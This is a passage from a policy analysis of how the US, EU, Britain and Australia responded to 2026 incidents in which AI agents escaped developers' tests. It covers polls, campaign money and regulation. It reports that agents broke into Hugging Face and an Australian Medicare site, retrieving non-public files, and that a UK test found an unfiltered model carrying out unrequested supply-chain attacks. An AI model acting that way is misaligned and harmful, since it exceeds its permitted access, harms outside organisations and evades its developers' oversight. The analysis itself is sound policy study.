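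A comparison of historical crises, including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, suggests five more specific conditions for an international agreement. The first is an *existing institution* that can act quickly. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance. It helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and that the Soviet Union was already a member. AI has no institution of comparable standing. CAISI can test models only if developers consent, and it has no authority abroad.

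The summer's incidents were strongest on *clear attribution*. OpenAI identified its own agents and published a report, whereas investigators of a pandemic might never know whether AI had helped to cause it. *Harm across borders* was slight. Hugging Face has users around the world, but the break-in caused nothing comparable to radioactive fallout landing on Sweden. *Political alignment* was missing both between the American parties and among the major powers, although the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Legislators had audits and incident reports as *available solutions*, but nobody had a proven way to contain highly capable agents.

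These conditions are plausible, but they come from a handful of cases and seem helpful rather than necessary. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole and before companies had substitutes ready to sell.

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier development proposed a longer list of criteria in 2026. They had in mind disasters such as AI-assisted pandemics or attacks on power grids, but their criteria can also be applied to the summer's incidents.

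| Criterion | The incidents of summer 2026 | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event is likely to happen | It happened, at more than one company | Yes |
| It comes early enough for a response | Unknown, because nobody agrees how close the greater danger is | Unclear |
| It makes a strong impression | No reported deaths, and little visible disruption to daily life | Mostly no |
| It is sudden | The attack took three days, but the details emerged over six weeks | Partly |
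| It is unexpected | Specialists had warned of agents escaping, but cooperation among hundreds was new | Partly |
| People attribute it to AI | OpenAI confirmed it | Yes |
| It turns people against further AI development | Some legislators proposed bans, while the White House chose defence and voluntary controls | Partly |
| A response is ready | Detailed bills existed, but their supporters disagreed about state laws | Partly |

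The researchers predicted that a cyberattack would mostly lead people to use more AI for defence, because the skill that finds a security flaw can also help repair it. The response to Mythos fits this prediction closely. Within two months, its alarming ability had become a reason to give more government offices access to Mythos.

The researchers list that response as a failure because they judge each event by whether it creates hostility to AI development. Someone who thinks better security is the right answer to a cyber threat would judge the same events differently. The researchers conclude that governments should not wait for a warning that produces adequate action, because one may never come. That is a persuasive argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that a halt is the right measure in the meantime.

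### The case for light rules

Opponents of stricter rules can point out that the incidents did little damage. There were no reported deaths, the best-known incident began in a test that told models to look for weaknesses, and the companies disclosed the incidents and paused work without being ordered to. If regulation is meant to make developers careful, they were arguably becoming more careful already. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. On this view, limits on development would delay useful products and security tools to prevent a disaster that nobody has shown to be likely.

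They can also argue that legislators do not yet know what to regulate. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws identify dangerous models mainly by how much computing it took to train them, and more efficient methods could make a smaller model just as capable. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047. A statute with the wrong threshold would burden some companies needlessly while missing others, and Congress rarely repairs technical laws quickly. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors partly anticipated this by letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

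*AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025, before these incidents, gave the most developed argument against strict limits. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they think this leaves time to correct mistakes. They would rather build resilience, meaning defences that work against many kinds of failure, than restrict who may build powerful models. They argue that restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies and make any failure there more serious. They also want governments to gather much better evidence about AI's risks.

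The summer's events weaken this case in one respect, because slow adoption by hospitals and offices gives little protection against an agent that escapes from its developer's laboratory, where companies use new models first. The companies' pauses are also less reassuring than they appear, because OpenAI took a week after the attack to work out that its agents were responsible.

But this does not justify every proposal in Congress. A ban on superintelligence would impose a large burden on the basis of disputed forecasts, which the Hugging Face break-in does little to settle. The argument for waiting applies best to measures of that kind and least to the slow preparatory work that any later limit would need, such as licensing auditors and writing reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main regulations. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February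 2026 and rated Astra "Critical" about seven months later. If Congress waits for the next serious incident before it starts, a more capable generation of models could be in use before the rules are ready.

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to defend on either view, because it costs little and would supply the evidence that opponents of stricter rules say is missing. California's SB 53 already requires it, but a developer must report losing control of a model only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face as a loss of control.

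## How AI risk became a partisan issue in the United States

By July 2026, most Republicans in Congress spoke well of AI and most Democrats criticised it, although the main House bills on frontier AI, introduced that month, had a sponsor from each party. The two parties' voters were much closer in their views. *Polarisation*, the growth of a gap between the parties' positions on an issue, can happen among politicians, voters or both, and for AI the evidence is much stronger for politicians.

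### What voters told pollsters

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Majorities of both parties said it should. The researchers had expected a party divide, because Democrats usually support regulating business more than Republicans do, but party had no significant effect on the answers after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age.

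Democrats and Republicans with similar ideologies and backgrounds did not differ detectably in their answers, but overall the two parties were 12 points apart. Holding ideology constant removes much of what people ordinarily mean by a party gap, because most conservatives are Republicans.

Two later polls found wider gaps. Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings about various people and things, including AI, on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Newsmax reported the answers on AI by party. In September the AP-NORC Center asked American adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

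| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| NBC, March 2026 | Negative feelings about AI | 56% | 33% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The polls asked different questions, and the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question, so these figures don't establish that it doubled in seventeen months. In the April 2025 poll, the gap was 12 points on regulation, 7 on the threat to humanity and zero on whether AI would make people more productive. Each party's figure in the NBC poll could also be off by about five points, though that is far too little to explain a 23-point gap.

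Polls that repeat a question are better evidence of change. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference within the margin of error. Overall opinion had therefore barely moved in the year before the Hugging Face break-in. In December 2025 Fox News found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The rise was 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have been smaller among Republicans. This suggests that the partisan gap among voters was widening slightly.

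Differences in poll wording and answer options can create a false trend in public concern about the speed of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. In these figures, concern appears to rise in spring and then fall during a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies. However, Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Excluding those respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75%, and concern would appear to have fallen steadily all year. When Fox News asked registered voters about the "use" of AI instead of its development, about 60% thought it was moving too quickly.

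Polls on whether people like AI also vary with how many respondents are neutral or unsure. NBC found 26% positive and 46% negative, with more than a quarter of voters neutral or unsure. Fox News found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable, with only about 3% expressing no opinion. So 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably in the Fox poll, but only 33% had positive feelings about it in NBC's.

The parties agree on some questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65% of them, and a majority in each party, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly everyone can agree with that because agreeing requires no trade-off, and about as many people gave the same answer about protecting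 workers. When Fox asked in December who should regulate AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In an NBC poll in March, 20% of voters said Republicans would handle AI better, 19% said Democrats would, and 33% said neither party was doing a good job. Bill McInturff, a Republican whose firm helped conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs". Six months later, only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their party was better on AI.

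### How members of Congress divided

In 2024, House leaders set up an AI task force with twelve members from each party, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. In June 2026, Anusha Mathur, a journalist at the news site NOTUS, tried to measure how much of that agreement was left. She searched for public statements and bills on AI and found enough to classify 256 members of Congress as positive about AI, critical of it or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view.

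Mathur describes her method as subjective, and it probably exaggerates the split over AI itself. She usually counted a member as critical for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws, and as positive for wanting to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. A member could easily favour both. Part of the gap therefore reflects the parties' old disagreement about regulation, which would appear in a survey about almost any industry.

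Democrats were evidently less comfortable opposing AI than Republicans were supporting it. When Mathur emailed all the members to check her classification, anxious Democratic press officers called to say that "critical" was too simple. She moved about a dozen Democrats to "mixed", which lowered the critical share by about nine points. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member listed as very positive.

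Comparing the NOTUS survey with the polls suggests that Republican politicians were further from their voters on AI than Democratic politicians were. A third of Republican voters had negative feelings about AI and half thought it was developing too fast, but fewer than one in seven Republican members were critical of it. The survey and the polls used different scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large to come from wording alone.

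Members of both parties traced the division to Donald Trump. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican, called the president's leadership crucial and warned that more regulation would stifle innovation. As with climate, a president's position showed other politicians where their party stood. By then, Republican voters had heard the same message for eighteen months, but many had not adopted it.

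### How a new issue acquires party lines

When an issue is new, legislators have no party position to follow, so they judge a bill partly by what it resembles. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines this process in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. It identifies four choices by sponsors that can make a bill partisan: how to define the problem, which policy tool to use, whose support to seek, and which established area of policy, such as policing or insurance, to attach the bill to. Each area has its own lobbyists and familiar arguments. The paper calls choosing the area with the most favorable politics "subsystem shopping".

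Idaho is the clearest example of a threatened industry giving Republicans a reason to favour regulation. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents at the committee hearing denied any racial bias, Chaney argued for transparency instead, saying that "we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly got out of committee, and the legislature passed it unanimously after an amendment removed the bias requirement. Its most energetic supporter was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail and would lose business if the software led judges to release more defendants.

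In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. It passed easily with votes from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied solely on AI to select people for in-person interviews to report the race of their applicants. Some Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it carried no penalties.

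Colorado passed two AI laws in successive years. The 2021 law dealt with discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations wanted it stopped or drastically changed, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, although it was the tougher measure. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses spoke against it. The comparison is suggestive, but the bills differed in so many ways, including whether they regulated companies or the government, that it cannot show which difference explains the votes.

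Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed on more specific questions. More Democrats than Republicans favored formal government regulation (67% to 38%), and more thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits (51% to 18%).

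The survey is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than of disagreement, because it could have missed a moderate difference. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, and about 43 of those were Democrats. With so few people, a gap of less than about 18 points would usually not be statistically significant. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of party conflict.

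Still, the theory helps explain what happened later in Congress. The paper warns that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus" in which Republicans accept a mild rule to avoid a stricter one, while Democrats accept it as a first step. Members of both parties could support a task force or a call for transparency for those reasons. By 2026 the proposals included licensed auditors and federal shutdown orders, which are much stricter. Republicans were defining the problem as competition with China, while Democrats increasingly defined it as the power of a few rich companies. Developers had also organised. The industry's witnesses in the Colorado facial recognition debate were a trade association and one young company, but four years later AI investors were running one of the largest campaign funds in the country.

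### Divisions inside the parties

The best-known Republican critic of the AI industry is Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he and others in his party were worried about the unchecked spread of the data centres that train and run AI models, and about their effect on electricity prices. Earlier that year, seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Unlike members of Congress, Republicans who hold state office have a direct interest in keeping the power to regulate.

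Data centres divided Republicans further in 2026. A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, found that both parties had turned from mostly positive to clearly negative about data centres, and that Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Trump kept defending data centres while, according to PBS, politicians of both parties distanced themselves from them, but he admitted that they needed "a little public relations help".

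Democrats were also divided. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, sponsored a bill for a national moratorium on data centres. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* notes that Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, welcomed data centres while more than a dozen of the state's cities and counties imposed moratoria. Some Democrats share the Republican worry about falling behind China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that campaign money from the industry was also affecting members.

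Safety advocates and critics of big business are sometimes on opposite sides. In North Carolina, a committee with ties to Anthropic spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from her left.

### What the campaign money bought

A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2026, two super PAC networks opposed each other over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its main donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and received some of its money from Anthropic. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

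NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported these totals while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress elected | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 | 85% |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 | 59% |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would still have a success rate of 83%. Something like this seems to have happened, since the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in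 South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost, which can be true only if she was counting a much smaller group of candidates. Because Democrats did so well that year, a network's record also depended on how many Republicans it had supported.

Leading the Future had good reasons to back likely winners. A safe incumbent will still be in Congress for it to lobby after the election, and blocking a bill requires fewer allies than passing one. But its support did not guarantee that a candidate would agree with it. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

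The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Sledge examined federal campaign records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). NDTV Profit puts their spending on Bores's race nearer $23 million, with $8 million from Leading the Future against him and $15 million from Public First for him.

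On these figures, the AI money supporting Bores was nearly twice the AI money against him, so his defeat is poor evidence that spending decided the race, although many people took it as proof that the industry could destroy a politician who regulated it. The spending against him may still have frightened other legislators, which Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks was its purpose. An election result doesn't show how many bills legislators were too afraid to introduce.

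The victory also lost Leading the Future some support. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October. By then both networks had largely pulled back from directly supporting candidates in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, even though Leading the Future still had $34 million. He also found that it had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

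The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future and a sister group spent between $4 million and $5 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned partly on better protection for children online. The winners Public First had supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's main AI law.

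### What the vote was about

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, and several had campaigned against the technology industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who ally themselves with AI companies. It cites Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who made data centres central to their campaigns and beat Republican incumbents.

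The exit polls give some support to this view. According to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that more than half of voters called "AI data centers" a major factor, but that is a narrower subject than AI and data centres. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* explains that the polling firm SSRS conducted the exit polls for a group of broadcasters and the Associated Press, so the networks' figures do not independently confirm one another.

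In the same polls, nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. The other leading concerns were corruption, the economy and the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). When CNN asked voters for their single most important issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). These figures add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not one of the options.

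Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) included AI in a long list of issues and asked respondents for their first and second choices.

| Issue | First choice | First or second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of living | 29% | 46% |
| Political corruption | 14% | 29% |
| Jobs and the economy | 10% | 23% |
| The state of democracy | 13% | 22% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% | 4% |

AI probably mattered more to voters in November than in June, after the summer's break-ins and months of campaigning about data centres. But most of the difference between 4% and 56% must come from the different question formats. People who rate each issue separately can call them all major factors, whereas people who may name only two have to leave out the rest. The two-issue question is a better guide to what would change someone's vote.

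CBS's results suggest that data centres changed relatively few votes. Most voters who opposed having one in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a strong national swing helped Democrats win in places they had not won for years, and Trump's approval rating was 38%. An unpopular president and high prices could have produced much the same result without AI.

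Voters also worried about AI for different reasons. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% the loss of jobs. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked to choose between that and AI escaping human control. A few candidates talked about the larger danger. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI risked human extinction. But the 43 cities that voted to restrict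 data centres were making decisions about land, water and power.

Democrats who want frontier AI rules will still need Republican votes in 2027, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate. Focusing on data centres is a natural way to seek those votes, since Republican voters already share the complaints about them. Jacobson and colleagues would call this subsystem shopping. It could work, but the resulting law might not address frontier AI. A legislator who has promised cheaper electricity can keep that promise by making data centres pay for their own power stations, which would not make developers any better at controlling their AI agents.

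## How the European Union, Britain and Australia responded to AI risk

The agents that escaped from American developers' tests in 2026 reached websites in Europe and Australia as well as the United States, so other democracies faced many of the same warning signs. Some also had the same official advice. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a security flaw and its exploitation, so assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026).

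By then the European Union had written precautions into law, and Britain was paying scientists to find out how dangerous AI models were. Australia had decided against a dedicated AI law six months earlier but would soon reverse that decision.

### The EU's duties for the largest models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and designed it mainly around uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. The final law kept binding rules, which have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

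The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill in the US House. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise, according to the Arabic news site Arab48, it must test the model for weaknesses and possible misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

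These duties are fairly mild precautions. Developers do most of the testing themselves and need no licence to release a model. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed and Meta has refused to sign.

### What the Commission has enforced

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

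The European Commission first used its new powers that month, when its AI Office sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in these dealings, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Receiving a request does not mean a company is accused of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate.

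The Commission's language sharpened after more agent incidents came to light. "The AI Act is fully enforced," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September, adding that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously threatened a recall over particular incidents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents.

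"Fully enforced" was an exaggeration. By early December, the only known steps were inquiries, with no fine and no restriction on a model. The procedural rules for fines were still a draft in mid-October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Some lawyers also think the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the ones that caused the trouble. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a company facing a large fine would probably challenge it in court.

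### The Omnibus and the rules Europe postponed

The Act's other main part covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI inside products such as medical devices. Most of the duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

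In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting European competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness was widely cited in Brussels, called for a pause on the high-risk rules that September. When the Commission proposed the delay in November, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

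In an open letter, 127 civil society groups called the wider package, which also loosened data protection rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities worried that delay would leave people's fundamental rights less protected, and suggested keeping the original date for some duties. The argument about standards was a good reason to postpone the technical requirements, but a weaker reason to postpone simple ones, such as registering a system or telling people about it.

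The Omnibus postponed rules against harms that researchers have documented for years, such as biased hiring software, but kept the duties for systemic-risk models on schedule, although the risk they address is unverified. The most likely reason is that the postponed high-risk duties fall on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. Hardly any legitimate business stood to lose from another measure in the package, a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The ban took effect on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

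### Britain's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It tests frontier models, often before release, studies how well their safeguards hold, and publishes much of what it finds. It depends on agreements with developers and cannot block a release.

In April 2026 the institute published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in Washington. The test was to break into a simulated company network completely, which takes 32 steps and which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. No defenders were watching the network, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded one. The Australian Cyber Security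 Centre (2026) reported the same month that a frontier model often got stuck in tests on networks with internal barriers and needed an expert's help to continue.

The institute also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and the public version of Astra, with its filters on, might behave better. But the unfiltered result is the relevant one for accidents during internal use, because developers often run models internally without those filters,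 as OpenAI was doing when one of its agents entered an Australian government website.

### No British law

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

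More than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign to have superintelligence formally recognised as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign through the group ControlAI. She wants guardrails, but also more investment in British AI because the country relies entirely on American and Chinese models. Recognition alone would not bind any developer, and the supporters make up less than a tenth of the two houses' members. The prime minister who took office in the summer offered them some encouragement by giving the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings.

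Britain has probably got better evidence for its money than any other government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* that the institute's research informs policy and helps protect businesses and infrastructure. The research can certainly help defenders, but Parliament would need many months to pass a law and set up a regulator, and the government has so far started on neither, despite the time its early warnings gave it.

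### The Medicare breach

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, lists separate reviews of copyright, healthcare and medical device rules. The government was more willing to spend on defence, and on 11 June 2026 it announced another A$89.3 million over four years for cyber security (Tony Burke, *Securing our future*).

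Eight days later, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

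| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

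A duty to report incidents quickly would have helped only with the last 38 days. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and found out by searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, so a reporting law also needs to require companies to monitor agents while they run.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government sites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Kwon said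 OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic told the inquiry that it knew of no such incidents involving Australian government sites.

The committee, with chairs from both Labor and the opposition Liberal Party, wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside AI companies, and it wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator with power to penalise companies that refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. The police had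 not opened an investigation of OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

None of this binds developers yet. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, but the review only asked officials to consider requiring incident reporting, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

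Albanese had committed himself to national AI standards in July, two months before anyone in his government knew about the breach, and parliament set up the committee in August. The process was therefore already under way, but the breach made the plans more specific and harder to abandon. Albanese called its direct effects minor.

### Explaining the differences

| | European Union | Britain | Australia |
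| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding duties for frontier models | Since August 2025 | None | Planned for 2027 |
| Elections | Proportional for the European Parliament | Single-member districts | Single-member districts, with a proportional Senate |
| Frontier developers at home | A few, chiefly Mistral | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | None of any size |

Voters' preferences explain little of the difference in how these governments regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Putting safety first gave a proposal a 12-point advantage, about four times the effect of either who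 held authority or whether the proposal was national or international. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and respondents in all three preferred government authority to self-regulation. Yet Germany has binding rules for frontier AI through the EU, Britain has none, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary promises.

Survey respondents did not have to give anything up, so their answers cannot show how much innovation people would really sacrifice. The survey also left out Australia, but Australians seem at least as wary. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an August poll in which 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

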